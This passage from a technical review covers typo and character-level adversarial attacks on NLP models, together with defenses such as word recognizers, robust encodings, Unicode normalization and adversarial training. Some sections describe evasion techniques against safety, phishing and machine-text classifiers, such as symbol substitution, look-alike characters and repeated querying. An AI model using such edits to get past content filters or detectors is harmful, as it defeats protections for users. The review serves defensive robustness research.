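Longer problems were harder to recover. Zhuo and colleagues put irrelevant background before each question, which hardly affected accuracy on unedited text (94.1% without background, 93.2% with the longest version). With one insertion per character, the longest background reduced accuracy from 43.4% to 5.2%. A fixed number of edits had less effect on long reviews than on short ones, but here the number of edits grew with the length of the text.

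### Typos and compressed models

People often run language models in compressed form. Quantization, for instance, can store each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16, which saves memory but loses some precision. In *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models*, Ayadi, Daróczi and colleagues (2026) tested whether quantization makes models more sensitive to imperfect input. They designed nine character-level and six word-level changes, including typos, swapped letters, digits in place of letters, emoji and slang, and applied them at random at two intensities. The lower intensity means one change in a short question, such as "teh" for "the". They compared Llama 3 8B with five 4-bit versions of it on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions.

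The 4-bit versions stayed close to the original in accuracy under all 15 changes. Ayadi and colleagues also say that quantization makes models more robust, but the improvement they report is in how well a model's uncertainty separates its wrong answers from its right ones. Several of the 4-bit models did better on this measure when the questions contained noise. This can help users decide when to distrust an answer, but it doesn't mean that the compressed models get more answers right.

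Zhao, Zhuo, Ayadi and their colleagues did not search for the most damaging edits within a budget, so their results do not measure the worst case for these models.

### Why one letter can disturb more than one word

A missing letter can change a model's input more than a missing word when edits are counted in tokens. Dropping the "p" from "development" turns one token into three, which takes three edits (one replacement and two insertions), while deleting the whole word takes one.

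In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) measured this effect for five tokenizers. They gave either each character a 10% chance of being randomly replaced or each word a 10% chance of being removed. They then computed the Levenshtein distance between the token sequences before and after the edits and divided it by the number of tokens in the clean text.

| Tokenizer | Words removed | Characters replaced | Ratio |
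|---|---|---|---|
| WordPiece | 0.09 | 0.72 | 7.8 |
| SentencePiece | 0.09 | 0.86 | 9.8 |
| GPT-2 | 0.11 | 0.71 | 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.11 | 0.66 | 6.2 |
| Llama | 0.11 | 0.69 | 6.6 |

At equal noise rates, character noise disturbed the token sequence six to ten times as much as word noise. Tao and colleagues sometimes describe this ratio as the effect of a single edit, but equal rates produce different numbers of edits. At a rate of 10%, a text of 110 characters and 20 words receives about eleven character edits but loses only two words. The gap per edit is much smaller. Replacing one character changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, while removing one word changed 1.0 to 1.7.

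The researchers then looked at what this does to models. They began with nine sentence-embedding models, which turn a sentence into a list of numbers so that a program can compare meanings. For each model they measured how well its similarity scores agreed with human ones as the noise rate $\varepsilon$ increased. The share of the clean quality that survived roughly followed

$$\frac{\rho(\varepsilon)}{\rho(0)}\approx e^{-k\varepsilon}$$

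where $\rho$ is the agreement with people and $k$ is the rate of decline. When words were missing, $k$ lay between 1.41 and 1.57 for all nine models. With $k=1.5$, the formula predicts that 64% of the quality survives the loss of 30% of the words, and the measured range was 63% to 65%. For character noise, $k$ ranged from 5.68 to 8.70, and the models kept only 51% to 63% of their quality at a rate of 10%.

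Part of the difference again comes from comparing character noise and word removal at equal rates. If each character has a 10% chance of changing, a five-letter word has a $1-0.9^5=41\%$ chance of containing at least one error. Removing 41% of the words would leave $e^{-1.5\times0.41}=54\%$ of the quality, which is within the range for character noise. This rough calculation suggests that a misspelt word was about as bad for these models as a missing one, whereas human readers handle misspelt words much better.

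The differences between models seem to come largely from their tokenizers. Under character noise, the models' curves varied by 14.2% around their average, but among models with the same tokenizer the variation was 5.6% in one group and 8.6% in another. Tao and colleagues also kept the share of corrupted characters fixed while grouping them into longer runs, which breaks fewer words. As the runs grew from one character to twelve, the disturbance per token fell from 0.73 to 0.36, and the variation between models fell from 14.3% to 5.6%.

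The training objective also matters. The researchers trained eight models of different designs to give sentences with related meanings similar representations. Before this training, the models' rates of decline under missing words ranged from 2.1 to 9.7, and afterwards they ranged from 1.41 to 1.57. The trained models still varied more under character noise (13.0%) than under word noise (2.8%). How one such model handles missing words can therefore be used to predict how another will, but typos require a separate test for each tokenizer.

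Tao and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities of 18 generative language models, including versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral, before and after the noise. They used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and at most 0.69. At 10% character noise, the divergence ranged from 0.24 for Llama 2 7B to 0.36 for the two largest Qwen2.5 models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters. Larger Qwen models were more sensitive than smaller ones in this test, which seems to contradict the results of Zhao and colleagues for Gemma and OLMo. But the two measures can give different results, because a model's probabilities can shift considerably while its most likely answer stays the same.

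### Changing the tokens but not the text

A typo removes or alters some of the information in a word and also makes the tokenizer split the word differently. To study the splitting alone, Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, changed a text's tokens but not its characters. For example, they could feed the model "prob" and "able" instead of the single token "probable". Language models rarely see such splits in training, because the tokenizer always splits a given text the same way.

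Jain and colleagues followed OLMo-2 7B through its training and measured how far an unusual split of the text into tokens moved the model's internal representation of a programming problem. The displacement shrank during training in every layer examined except the last, where it grew. In those earlier layers, the model gradually learned to represent different splits of the same text more similarly, although nobody had trained it to do so. Typos produced a similar pattern. The remaining differences still affected the output. Some unusual splits made the model fail problems it could otherwise solve, and others led it to solutions it had not found with the normal split.

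Zhuo and colleagues tested a more extreme version, giving models each character of a problem as a separate token, with no noise. The accuracy figures are for GSM8K.

| Model | Normal tokens | One token per character |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 95.6% | 93.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.2% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.9% | 24.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.6% | 88.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.8% | 69.6% |

The largest Qwen model lost less than three points, while the smallest lost more than half its accuracy. If typos did harm mainly by splitting words apart, they should barely affect large recent models.

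Misleading tokens may do more harm than small ones. When Zhuo and colleagues inserted one "A" after each character, Qwen3-30B solved only 3.2% of the problems, fewer than when they inserted two. The tokenizer had merged many of the A's with neighbouring letters into single tokens. When the researchers forced it to keep every character separate, the anomaly disappeared. Ordinary typos create misleading tokens in the same way, such as the "elf" that appears when someone adds an "f" to "development".

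The number of tokens an edit changes explains only part of the damage it does. Tao and colleagues found that deleting a word moved the sentence's representation about three times as far as a character edit that changed the same number of tokens. A misspelt word still carries some of its meaning, unlike a deleted one.

### Bytes, letters and other tokenizers

A model that takes single characters or bytes as input has no larger tokens for a typo to break. Tao and colleagues gave the same sentence-embedding training to CANINE, a character-level model, and to three models that use word pieces. At 10% character noise, CANINE kept 70% of its quality, while the others kept 49% to 55%. With missing words, all four did about equally well. CANINE also differs from the others in design and earlier training, so its advantage may not come entirely from using characters as input.

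*TokSuite* controls for such differences by training 14 language models, each with about a billion parameters, on the same mixture of data with the same design and starting values, varying only the tokenizer. Native speakers of five languages then altered simple multiple-choice questions in realistic ways. The table gives the relative loss of accuracy for some tokenizers. In the table, "noise" covers typos, spacing mistakes, scanning errors and look-alike letters.

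| Tokenizer | English spelling and grammar errors | English noise | Noise in other languages | Styled Unicode letters | Average over all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 8% | 10% | 18% | 51% | 17% |
| ByT5 (bytes) | 4% | 14% | 18% | 53% | 22% |
| XGLM | 10% | 12% | 22% | 11% | 22% |
| GPT-2 | 7% | 14% | 21% | 53% | 25% |
| Gemma-2 | 14% | 16% | 25% | 57% | 26% |
| Mean of all 14 | 11% | 15% | 21% | 53% | 24% |

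The byte-based model lost the least accuracy on English spelling and grammar errors, but under English noise it was hardly better than the mean. TokenMonster had the best overall result, with a vocabulary of only 32,000 tokens learned from English text alone. *TokSuite* suggests that TokenMonster represents the same word more consistently, for instance with and without a space in front. The tradeoff was lower accuracy on the unaltered questions. XGLM's tokenizer converts styled letters, such as bold or circled ones, to plain letters before the model receives them, which explains its one outstanding score.

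Model size made little difference. With the same tokenizer, the average loss was 26% for models of 300 million and one billion parameters, and 22% for one of seven billion. However, all the models are small by current standards. The general-knowledge part of the benchmark also starts from only 40 questions, so small gaps between tokenizers deserve little weight.

Korean also lets a model use units smaller than word pieces. Its script groups two or three letters into a square block for each syllable, and a computer usually treats the block as one character. Kim, Park and colleagues (2024), in *KOMBO*, built a model the size of BERT that takes the letters as input and combines them into syllables by the rules of the script. They compared it with BERT models that used other units and tested all the models with random typos on a Korean version of the inference task. These are the accuracies at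 a typo rate of 40%.

| Input unit | No typos | Insertions | Replacements | Deletions | Swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 64.7% | 60.5% | 61.4% | 51.3% | 51.3% |
| Syllables | 72.6% | 66.9% | 64.6% | 54.7% | 54.8% |
| Word pieces | 73.3% | 63.4% | 61.8% | 55.5% | 54.8% |
| *KOMBO* | 73.8% | 67.7% | 68.1% | 54.9% | 54.5% |

*KOMBO* was clearly better when letters were inserted or replaced, but it lost its advantage when they were deleted or swapped. Perhaps a missing or displaced letter breaks up the syllable block, so the rules combine the wrong letters. The model with plain letters lost few points to insertions and replacements, but its starting score was so much lower that it was never the best choice.

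### How the damage spreads inside a model

Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, tested how six kinds of random change to 300 Wikipedia passages affected four versions of GPT-2 and two small Qwen2.5 models. One measure was the normalised Levenshtein distance between a model's continuations of the clean and altered passages. For the smallest GPT-2, replacing 5% of the characters gave a distance of 0.54, keyboard typos 0.51, random replacement tokens 0.18 and synonyms 0.13.

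Here too, changing 5% of the characters affects far more than 5% of the words, because a five-letter word has a 23% chance of at least one error. Replacing 30% of the tokens at random gave a distance of 0.58, close to the 0.54 for character noise. A typo therefore seems to have disturbed GPT-2 nearly as much as an unrelated token in the same place, which fits the rough calculation for sentence embeddings.

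Chan and colleagues also compared the model's activations at each layer for clean and altered passages. Character replacements and keyboard typos reduced the similarity the most. Some of this reduction is an artefact, as the researchers acknowledge. A typo can add tokens and shift the ones after it, so the comparison may be between representations of different words.

One of their experiments compared chosen edits with random ones. They picked positions at random and used a gradient method based on *HotFlip* to find damaging replacement tokens. For comparison, they put random tokens in the same positions. The chosen tokens did more damage to the output of all six models. The experiment replaced whole tokens rather than editing characters, but its design is good because the number and position of the edits can't explain the difference.

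### Training on noisy text

Tao and colleagues also tested whether training on noisy text makes models less sensitive to noise. For a sentence-embedding model, they replaced half of the training pairs with pairs made of a clean sentence and its misspelt copy. The model then kept 59% of its quality at 10% character noise, up from 52%, but did slightly worse on clean text. Training on character noise alone helped only with character noise. Training on a mixture of character, word and keyboard noise slowed the decline under character noise just as well and also kept the model robust to missing words.

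For language models, the researchers continued training the upper layers on noisy text. Training with either character noise or word noise reduced the average divergence under character noise from 0.30 to 0.17, although the averages for the two kinds of training cover different numbers of models. Divergence under word noise fell only slightly in both cases, from 0.17 to 0.15. The gains varied from model to model, so the models responded less alike after training than before.

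Smaller divergences don't guarantee better answers. Tao and colleagues also added character noise while training two Qwen2.5 models to follow instructions, then measured their accuracy on news and film reviews. Each table cell gives accuracy after ordinary training, then after noisy training.

| Model and task | Clean text | 10% noise | 30% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, AG-News | 67% → 68% | 67% → 69% | 46% → 59% |
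| 1.5B, SST-2 | 90% → 87% | 79% → 77% | 57% → 62% |
| 7B, AG-News | 76% → 72% | 76% → 73% | 61% → 66% |
| 7B, SST-2 | 91% → 91% | 83% → 88% | 55% → 74% |

Clean accuracy was preserved in only two of the four runs, although the paper describes it as preserved. In the other two, accuracy fell by three or four points on clean text and was also lower at 10% noise. All four runs improved at 30% noise, but at that level nearly every word of average length contains an error, and few users make that many typos.

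### Why the scores are hard to compare

A "10% typo rate" means different things in different tests. The following table shows roughly how many changes each would make to the same text of 20 words and 110 characters.

| Test | Changes to the text |
|---|---|
| Charmer with $k=1$ | 1 |
| Zhao and colleagues, 10% | 2 |
| Zhao and colleagues, 70% | 14 |
| Tao and colleagues, 10% character noise | about 11 |
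| Tao and colleagues, 30% character noise | about 33 |
| Zhuo and colleagues, one insertion per character | 110 |

The same number of typos can produce very different scores depending on how the typos are generated. At a typo rate of 70%, the four-billion-parameter Gemma scored 38.8 in mathematics with keyboard-based typos and 12.0 with typos that ignored the keyboard. A model could therefore appear three times as robust just because its developers tested it with a gentler typo generator.

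Tran (2026) argues in *perturber* that when researchers write their own versions of the same text changes, small differences between the programs make the results impossible to compare directly. He proposes a shared catalogue of 68 changes in 11 families, including typos, look-alike letters, extra spaces and paraphrases. Except when a change relies on a language model, the same text, settings and random seed always produce the same output. Tran also cites Romanou and colleagues (2026), who found that a single change reversed the ranking of two models in 63% of cases.

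The changes in a shared catalogue may not preserve a text's meaning. Tran used Llama 3.3 70B to check whether the changes he considered natural and harmless did so. On average, the model labelled the meaning as unchanged 67% of the time. Some of the low scores reflect the model's limits, particularly on look-alike letters and structured data, but adding human judgments would make the catalogue more convincing.

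Averages can also hide changes in individual answers. One of Tran's edits replaces a word with another that people often confuse with it. On a set of science questions, this changed around fifty of each model's answers but left its accuracy almost the same, because about as many answers went from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Adversarial accuracy counts only the answers that become wrong, so a model with the same average score before and after random edits may still have many questions that an attacker can exploit.

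## Spelling correction and typo-resistant encodings

A program can repair a text before the classifier receives it. In its simplest form, this requires no change to the classifier, and one repair program can serve many classifiers. The program can also learn from unlabelled text, which is plentiful. An altered text often still contains the information needed to repair it. Human judges restored more than 80% of the words that CWBA had altered in reviews and news items.

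### A recognizer that predicts the intended word

Pruthi and colleagues put a small neural network in front of the classifier to predict the correct form of each word. The network receives a word's first letter, its last letter, and counts of each letter in between, but not their order. "Beautiful" and "beuatiful" therefore give it the same input. For other typos, it also relies on the surrounding words. The researchers put a random typo into each word of a set of film reviews and trained the network to reconstruct the originals.

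The network chooses from 10,000 words or answers "unknown", which happens often with rare words. Pruthi and colleagues tried three ways of handling an unknown word:

- pass it to the classifier unchanged;
- consult a second recognizer, trained on a larger set of film reviews with about 78,000 different words;
- replace it with a neutral word, "a".

The table gives the results for BERT on film reviews. The third column shows the average number of different inputs BERT receives for every 100 misspellings of a word.

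| Unknown words | Words still wrong | Inputs per 100 misspellings | Clean accuracy | After one edit | After two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recognizer | – | – | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Unchanged | 10.2% | 30.3 | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Second recognizer | 6.9% | 14.7 | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Neutral word | 10.6% | 11.3 | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

The second recognizer restored the most words, but the neutral word gave the highest accuracy under attack, probably because it leaves the attacker the fewest different inputs to try. On a paraphrase task, however, it replaced some correctly spelled names, and clean accuracy fell from 89.0% to 84.0%.

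### One code for a word and its typos

A recognizer sometimes predicts the wrong word, and nobody can test it on every misspelling. In *Robust Encodings*, Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020) wanted a defense they could check completely. They let the attacker put one typo into every word, as long as the first and last letters stayed the same. Even the four-word sentence "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 versions under this rule.

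Their solution replaces each word with a code instead of trying to recover the exact word. A table sorts 100,000 common words into clusters, and all the words in a cluster share one code. A typo gets the code of the most frequent word that could have produced it. A string more than one typo away from every word in the table becomes a placeholder. BERT is then trained on the codes, so this defense does require retraining the classifier.

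The paper illustrates the difficulty with five words: "at", "aunt", "abet", "about" and "abrupt". Some misspellings could come from two of them:

- "aut" from "at" or "aunt"
- "aet" from "at" or "abet"
- "abnt" from "aunt" or "abet"
- "abeut" from "abet" or "about"
- "abrut" from "about" or "abrupt"

If every typo must keep the code of its original word, "at" and "aunt" need the same code because "aut" is a typo of both. Other shared typos link the remaining words, so all five get one code and BERT can't tell "at" from "about". Giving each word its own code avoids this but lets the attacker change a word's code with a typo. A compromise is one code for "at", "aunt" and "abet", and another for "about" and "abrupt". The following table shows how many codes an attacker can produce from each word with at most one typo.

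| Word | One shared code | Two codes | Five codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| at | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| about | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| aunt | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| abrupt | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| abet | 1 | 2 | 4 |

With two codes, only the rare word "abet" remains vulnerable to typos. But BERT receives each cluster's most frequent word in place of the others, so "an abrupt ending" becomes "an about ending" and loses its criticism, even when nobody has attacked the text.

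Jones and colleagues choose the clusters by adding up two penalties. If $\rho(w)$ is the frequency of a word and $|B(w)|$ is the number of codes an attacker can produce from it, the penalty for instability is

$$\sum_w \rho(w)\,|B(w)|$$

The other penalty is for lost distinctions. For a cluster of two words with frequencies $p$ and $q$, their formula simplifies to $2pq/(p+q)$, which is small when either word is rare. The penalty is 0.005 for merging two words that each make up 0.5% of all text, but only about 0.00002 for merging one of them with a word that makes up 0.001%. The program starts with a separate code for every word and keeps merging clusters as long as this lowers the total penalty, which is 0.7 times instability plus 0.3 times lost distinctions.

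For 66% of the film-review sentences, every permitted misspelling produced the same sequence of codes, and most of the others had only a few possible sequences. The researchers could therefore run BERT on every possible sequence and calculate its exact robust accuracy, counting the very few sentences with over 10,000 sequences as failures. Robust accuracy on film reviews was 80.7%, compared with a clean accuracy of 83.1%. Across six tasks, robust accuracy averaged 71.3%. Pruthi and colleagues' recognizer reached at most 35.3% on the same tasks, and BERT alone reached at most 6.6%.

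The encodings did worse on tasks that depend on exact wording. On MNLI, they reduced clean accuracy from 84.6% to 69.1%. On RTE, robust accuracy was 49.8%, no better than chance.

### Charmer against both defenses

In 2024, Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested both defenses on SST-2, with and without the Pruthi-Jones constraints on which edits the attacker may make. They used Charmer to attack the whole system, including the repair step. The adversarial accuracies below are derived from the paper's other figures.

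| Defense | Clean accuracy | ASR with constraints | Adversarial accuracy with constraints | ASR without constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.43% | 96.65% | 3.1% | 100% |
| Recognizer | 88.53% | 70.34% | 26.3% | 100% |
| Encodings | 83.94% | 0.96% | 83.1% | 100% |

Without the constraints, neither defense kept any review from being misclassified. Successful attacks on the recognizer took an average of 1.28 edits, fewer than the 1.47 for BERT alone.

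Even with the constraints, the recognizer did much worse than in its original test, where accuracy was 68.0% after two edits. Charmer could make up to ten edits and replace a character with any lowercase letter, while Pruthi and colleagues allowed only neighbouring keys as replacements. The result for the encodings agrees with the original paper. A drop from 83.1% to 80.7% means that even a perfect attack within Jones and colleagues' rules would succeed on only about 3% of correctly classified reviews.

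### Removing one constraint at a time

Abad Rocamora and colleagues then removed each constraint in turn and kept the other four.

| Constraint removed | ASR, recognizer | ASR, encodings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.34% | 0.96% |
| No edits in words of fewer than four characters | 74.61% | 0.96% |
| No second edit in a word | 74.09% | 5.46% |
| No edit to the last character | 93.91% | 71.72% |
| No edit to the first character | 98.58% | 88.93% |
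| Lowercase English letters only | 99.22% | 98.09% |

The encodings depend most on the assumption that attackers use only lowercase letters. "ch@rming", for example, is not a permitted typo of any word in the table, so BERT receives the placeholder instead. An attacker can erase almost any word this way with one edit. The recognizer was trained on ordinary typos, so a symbol inside a word probably makes it predict the wrong word or "unknown".

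Both defenses also rely on a word's first and last letters being correct. The recognizer's input represents these letters separately, and the typos it was trained on never changed them. The encodings don't treat "xharming" as a typo of "charming", so they replace it with the placeholder. They give "pave" the code for "pave" even if the writer meant "wave".

Allowing edits in short words made no difference to the encodings because Jones and colleagues had built them to handle such edits, which their own attacker could already make (for example, changing "was" to "wis").

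The 5.46% for a second edit in the same word is probably too low. Two typos can erase a word as effectively as one symbol, but the first usually leaves the word's code unchanged, which gives Charmer's greedy search no signal that a second would help. An attacker who knew how the encodings work would try both typos together.

### Which edits should count

Abad Rocamora and colleagues conclude that these defenses give a false sense of robustness, and consider adversarial training more promising. That is a little harsh on the encodings, which did what Jones and colleagues promised against the typos their paper specified. The recognizer is harder to defend, since it often failed within the constraints once the attacker could make more than two edits.

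The dispute is mainly about which edits are realistic. Constraints like these do protect meaning. When Pruthi and colleagues checked 50 reviews that had fooled the classifier, 48 had kept their sentiment. But a defense for public use also has to handle readable edits that the constraints forbid, such as "ch@rming" or an extra space.

Extending the encodings to more kinds of typo would probably lower clean accuracy further. If the first letter may change, "good", "food", "mood" and "wood" all share misspellings, so either more words need the same code or more typos will change a word's code. Clean accuracy is already low. On the 872 reviews in the 2024 test, the recognizer caused 34 additional errors before any attack, and the encodings caused 74.

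Whether that loss is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. Suppose a share $p$ of the reviews comes from an attacker who follows the constraints. Average accuracy is then about $92.4-89.3p$ for BERT alone and $83.9-0.8p$ for the encodings. The two are equal at $p\approx0.10$, so the encodings help overall only if more than about one review in ten is an attack. (The recognizer is never the best of the three by this calculation.)

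### Cleaning up Unicode

Some edits that defeat the encodings are easy to reverse with fixed rules. Unicode normalization converts different ways of storing the same character to a single form. *Data interference* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of equivalence. Canonically equivalent characters should look the same, like the two ways of storing "é". Compatible characters have the same abstract meaning but may look different, like an ordinary "A" and the extra-wide "Ａ" of East Asian text. The Cyrillic "а" and the Latin "a" are neither, because they belong to different alphabets, so reversing a swap between them requires a separate table of look-alikes.

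Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, tested this kind of clean-up on nine classifiers that distinguish human-written from machine-written text. They removed invisible characters, used a table of 47 pairs to replace look-alike characters, and then applied Unicode normalization. This exactly restored 97% of the texts with invisible characters, but only 31% of those with look-alikes. After the look-alike texts were cleaned, the classifiers still detected 86% to 104% as many machine-written texts as they had before the attack.

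A larger table from the Unicode standard reversed 98.0% of the character replacements, compared with 61.8% for the smaller table. But it did not restore detection, and it made four of the nine classifiers flag more unedited human texts as machine-written.

The timing of the clean-up also matters. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), which presents another detector of machine-written text, reports that cleaning the training data removed the altered examples that the classifier could have learned from. The detector now trains on raw text and cleans only the texts it classifies.

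These tests used fixed attacks. An attacker who knows the table can look for a character that is missing from it. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) invokes Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should remain secure even when everything about it is public. Few tests of text cleaning meet this standard. *Baszta* (2026), which presents a Polish safety classifier, describes its own test as partly a closed loop because the program reversed changes its developers had made. *Adversarial Robustness in Smishing Detection* (2026) recommends Unicode normalization for classifiers of fraudulent text messages but leaves the testing to future work.

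Khan and P (2026) come closer to a proper test in *Antares-Smaug*. They study a model that assigns a text to one of several named options, and they finalized their cleaning program before testing it on attacks it was not designed for. The program reduced the success of the attacks it was built from by 72%, but reduced the success of newly worded inserted sentences by only 27%. A single new text succeeded 18% of the time on average. When the attacker could try 34 of them and keep the best, success rose to 84%. These attacks inserted whole sentences, so the figures don't carry over to character-level edits, but any attacker who can query the defended system gains the same advantage from repeated attempts.

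### Language models as correctors

A language model can use the whole sentence to repair a word and needs no list of permitted typos. *Large Language Model Sentinel* (2024) instructs a model to leave normal sentences alone and rewrite attacked ones without changing their meaning. *MaskPure* (2024) makes several copies of a text, hides some of the words in each, and has a language model fill the gaps. The classifier then labels each copy, and a vote over the labels decides the final one. Hiding and replacing words can remove a harmful misspelling without locating it first.

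The evidence for such methods is weak. In *Adversarial Text Purification* (2024), the prompt includes the correct label of the text that the language model has to repair. A real system wouldn't have that label, since predicting it is the classifier's job. A survey, *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), found no published attack designed to defeat *MaskPure* or *DiffuseDef*, a similar defense, so their reported robustness may not hold against an attacker who knows how they work.

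Automatic repair can fail even without such an attacker. *BitAbuse* (2025) used a character-level version of BERT to restore phishing messages with look-alike characters, and the model often failed when two or more altered characters were adjacent. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested a program that finds and repairs random letter swaps before a language model answers a question. Across eight combinations of four models and two question sets, the repairs never significantly improved accuracy, and in one combination they significantly reduced it. Each combination had only 100 questions, so the test could have missed small gains.

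Large language models may also have less need for a separate corrector. Zhuo and colleagues found that Qwen3-30B wrote out a clean version of almost every misspelt mathematics problem while solving it, without being told to. It failed only at typo rates of 70% and above, where it could no longer work out the original words.

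## Training classifiers on adversarial character edits

Adversarial training changes the classifier instead of repairing the text. During training, an attack edits each example to raise the model's loss, and the optimizer then updates the parameters to lower the loss on the edited text. The trained classifier runs at its normal speed and needs no list of permitted typos. The edits it learns to resist depend on the attack used in training.

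### An attack inside the training loop

Ordinary training looks for parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss on the original texts small. Adversarial training does the same for the worst text within the edit budget:

$$\min_\theta\ \operatorname*{mean}_{(S,y)}\ \max_{S'\in\mathcal{S}_k(S,\Gamma)}\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(S'),y)$$

In the inner maximization, the attacker searches for the edit that most increases the classifier's loss. The outer minimization is the usual training update, applied to the edited text. Finding the true maximum is rarely practical, so the model trains on the worst edit the attack finds.

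Each training update changes the model, so an edit that fooled it before may no longer work, and a different edit may now fool it. The attack therefore has to run again on every batch of texts. Attacking a finished model once and adding the results to the training set takes less computation, but those examples exploit the old model's weaknesses, and the retrained model may have different ones.

The formula above trains only on edited texts, which can cost a lot of accuracy on clean ones. TRADES, a method that Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced for image classifiers in 2019, keeps the usual loss on the original text and adds a penalty when the predictions on the original and the edited text differ:

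$$\mathcal{L}(f(S),y)+\beta\max_{S'\in\mathcal{S}_k(S,\Gamma)}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(S)\,\|\,p(S')\big)$$

Here $p(S)$ is the list of class probabilities for the text $S$. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\sum_i p_i(S)\ln\frac{p_i(S)}{p_i(S')}$, which is zero when the two lists are identical and grows as they differ more.

The correct label $y$ appears only in the first term. The penalty rewards consistency, whether or not the consistent answer is right, so the first term has to keep the model accurate. The weight $\beta$ sets the exchange rate between the two: at zero, TRADES is ordinary training, and as $\beta$ grows, the model gives up more accuracy on clean text in return for steadier predictions. (The original paper writes the weight as $1/\lambda$.)

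### One training step on one sentence

For example, Charmer with $k=1$ can edit the film review "it 's a charming and often affecting journey .", which is labeled positive. The review has 46 characters, so there are 93 places for an edit. Charmer tests a space at every place, then tries 56 options at each of the best 20, which takes 1,213 runs of the model in total. Suppose it changes "charming" to "%harming".

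The training program runs the model on both versions, computes the two terms, and adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the sum of those terms. The probabilities in this table are invented, and they change much more than they would in one real training step.

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "positive", original text | 95% | 94% |
| Probability of "positive", edited text | 30% | 45% |
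| Log-loss on the original | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| KL divergence | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| Total with $\beta=1$ | 1.01 | 0.62 |

The model has become slightly worse on the original text and much better on the edited text. This change lowers the total loss when $\beta=1$, but would raise it from 0.061 to 0.067 when $\beta=0.01$, so training with the smaller $\beta$ would change the parameters differently.

Charmer searches for the edit with the highest margin loss, while TRADES requires the one with the largest divergence. With two classes this makes little difference, because if the model is confident and correct on the original text, the edit that lowers the correct class's probability the most also produces the largest divergence.

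Nearly all the computation goes into the search. SST-2 has about 67,000 training texts, many of them short phrases. At roughly 1,200 runs per text, one pass through them takes about 80 million runs, or something like 15 hours at the speed Charmer's developers reached with BERT. *Robustness in Both Domains* later used an attack that needs less computation for training.

### How it differs from training on random typos

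Generating random typos takes much less computation than searching for adversarial edits. The program misspells occasional words at random and trains the classifier on the result. In the formula, an average over typos replaces the maximum.

If 12 of the 12,000 possible single edits to a review flip its label, a random edit has a 0.1% chance of being one of them. Over three passes through the training data, with a new random typo each time, the chance that the model is trained on any of the 12 is about 0.3%. An attacker who searches all 12,000 edits will always find one. Training on random typos therefore mostly teaches the model to handle the other 11,988 edits, which prepares it for most careless typing but helps very little against an attacker.

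The earliest work on both methods predates BERT. In 2017, Ebrahimi and colleagues used HotFlip to generate edits while training their news classifier, which was practical because gradient estimates let it find each edit with little computation. The trained classifier was harder to fool and made slightly fewer mistakes on clean text, but the attack still succeeded more than half the time.

Belinkov and Bisk trained translation systems on misspelt text in the same year. A system trained on one kind of noise learned to handle that kind but usually still did poorly on others. For example, training on scrambled letters helped little with the mistakes people make. A system trained on a mixture did reasonably well on every kind in the mixture, though its best scores were somewhat lower.

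In *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019) reported more hopeful results. They trained translation systems on a modest amount of random noise, made by deleting, inserting, replacing and swapping characters. The systems became much better at translating text with real spelling mistakes from Wikipedia's edit history, and did about as well as before on clean text. These results may differ from Belinkov and Bisk's because Belinkov and Bisk's artificial noise only rearranged letters or replaced them with neighbouring keys, while people also often add or drop letters.

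Neither translation project trained on edits chosen to mislead the model, so their results are good evidence about typos but weak evidence about adversarial edits to a classifier's input.

### Training BERT against Charmer

In 2024, Abad Rocamora and colleagues adversarially trained BERT-base on SST-2 for one epoch (a single pass through the training texts) with the TRADES objective, repeating the training from five random starting points. One version used edited texts from Charmer with $k=1$, and the other used texts from the word-replacing attack TextGrad with its recommended settings.

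They then attacked the trained models at the character level with Charmer again, at $k=1$. For token-level attacks they used TextFooler, which replaces words with near-synonyms. The figures after the ± signs are the spread over the five runs.

| Training | Clean accuracy | ASR, one character edit | ASR, TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.43% | 64.02% | 95.16% |
| Charmer, $k=1$ | 87.20 ± 1.34% | 20.34 ± 1.17% | 95.17 ± 1.15% |
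| TextGrad | 80.94 ± 0.60% | 67.34 ± 4.87% | 71.36 ± 3.63% |

Training with Charmer cut the success rate of single-character attacks by more than two thirds but had no measurable effect on TextFooler's success rate. Training with TextGrad did make TextFooler less successful, but it lowered clean accuracy by more than twice as much as training with Charmer.

Multiplying clean accuracy by one minus the ASR gives the adversarial accuracies. (The product of two averages can differ slightly from the average over the five runs.)

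| Training | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy, one character edit | Adversarial accuracy, TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.4% | 33.3% | 4.5% |
| Charmer, $k=1$ | 87.2% | 69.5% | 4.2% |
| TextGrad | 80.9% | 26.4% | 23.2% |

On the 872 test reviews, Charmer training led to about 46 fewer correct answers on clean text and about 316 more under a one-edit attack. As with the encodings, the benefit depends on how common attacks are. Charmer training raises average accuracy only if an attacker edits more than about 13% of the reviews. For TextGrad training, with TextFooler as the attacker, the threshold is 38%, and few classifiers are attacked that often.

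### Testing the researchers' reading

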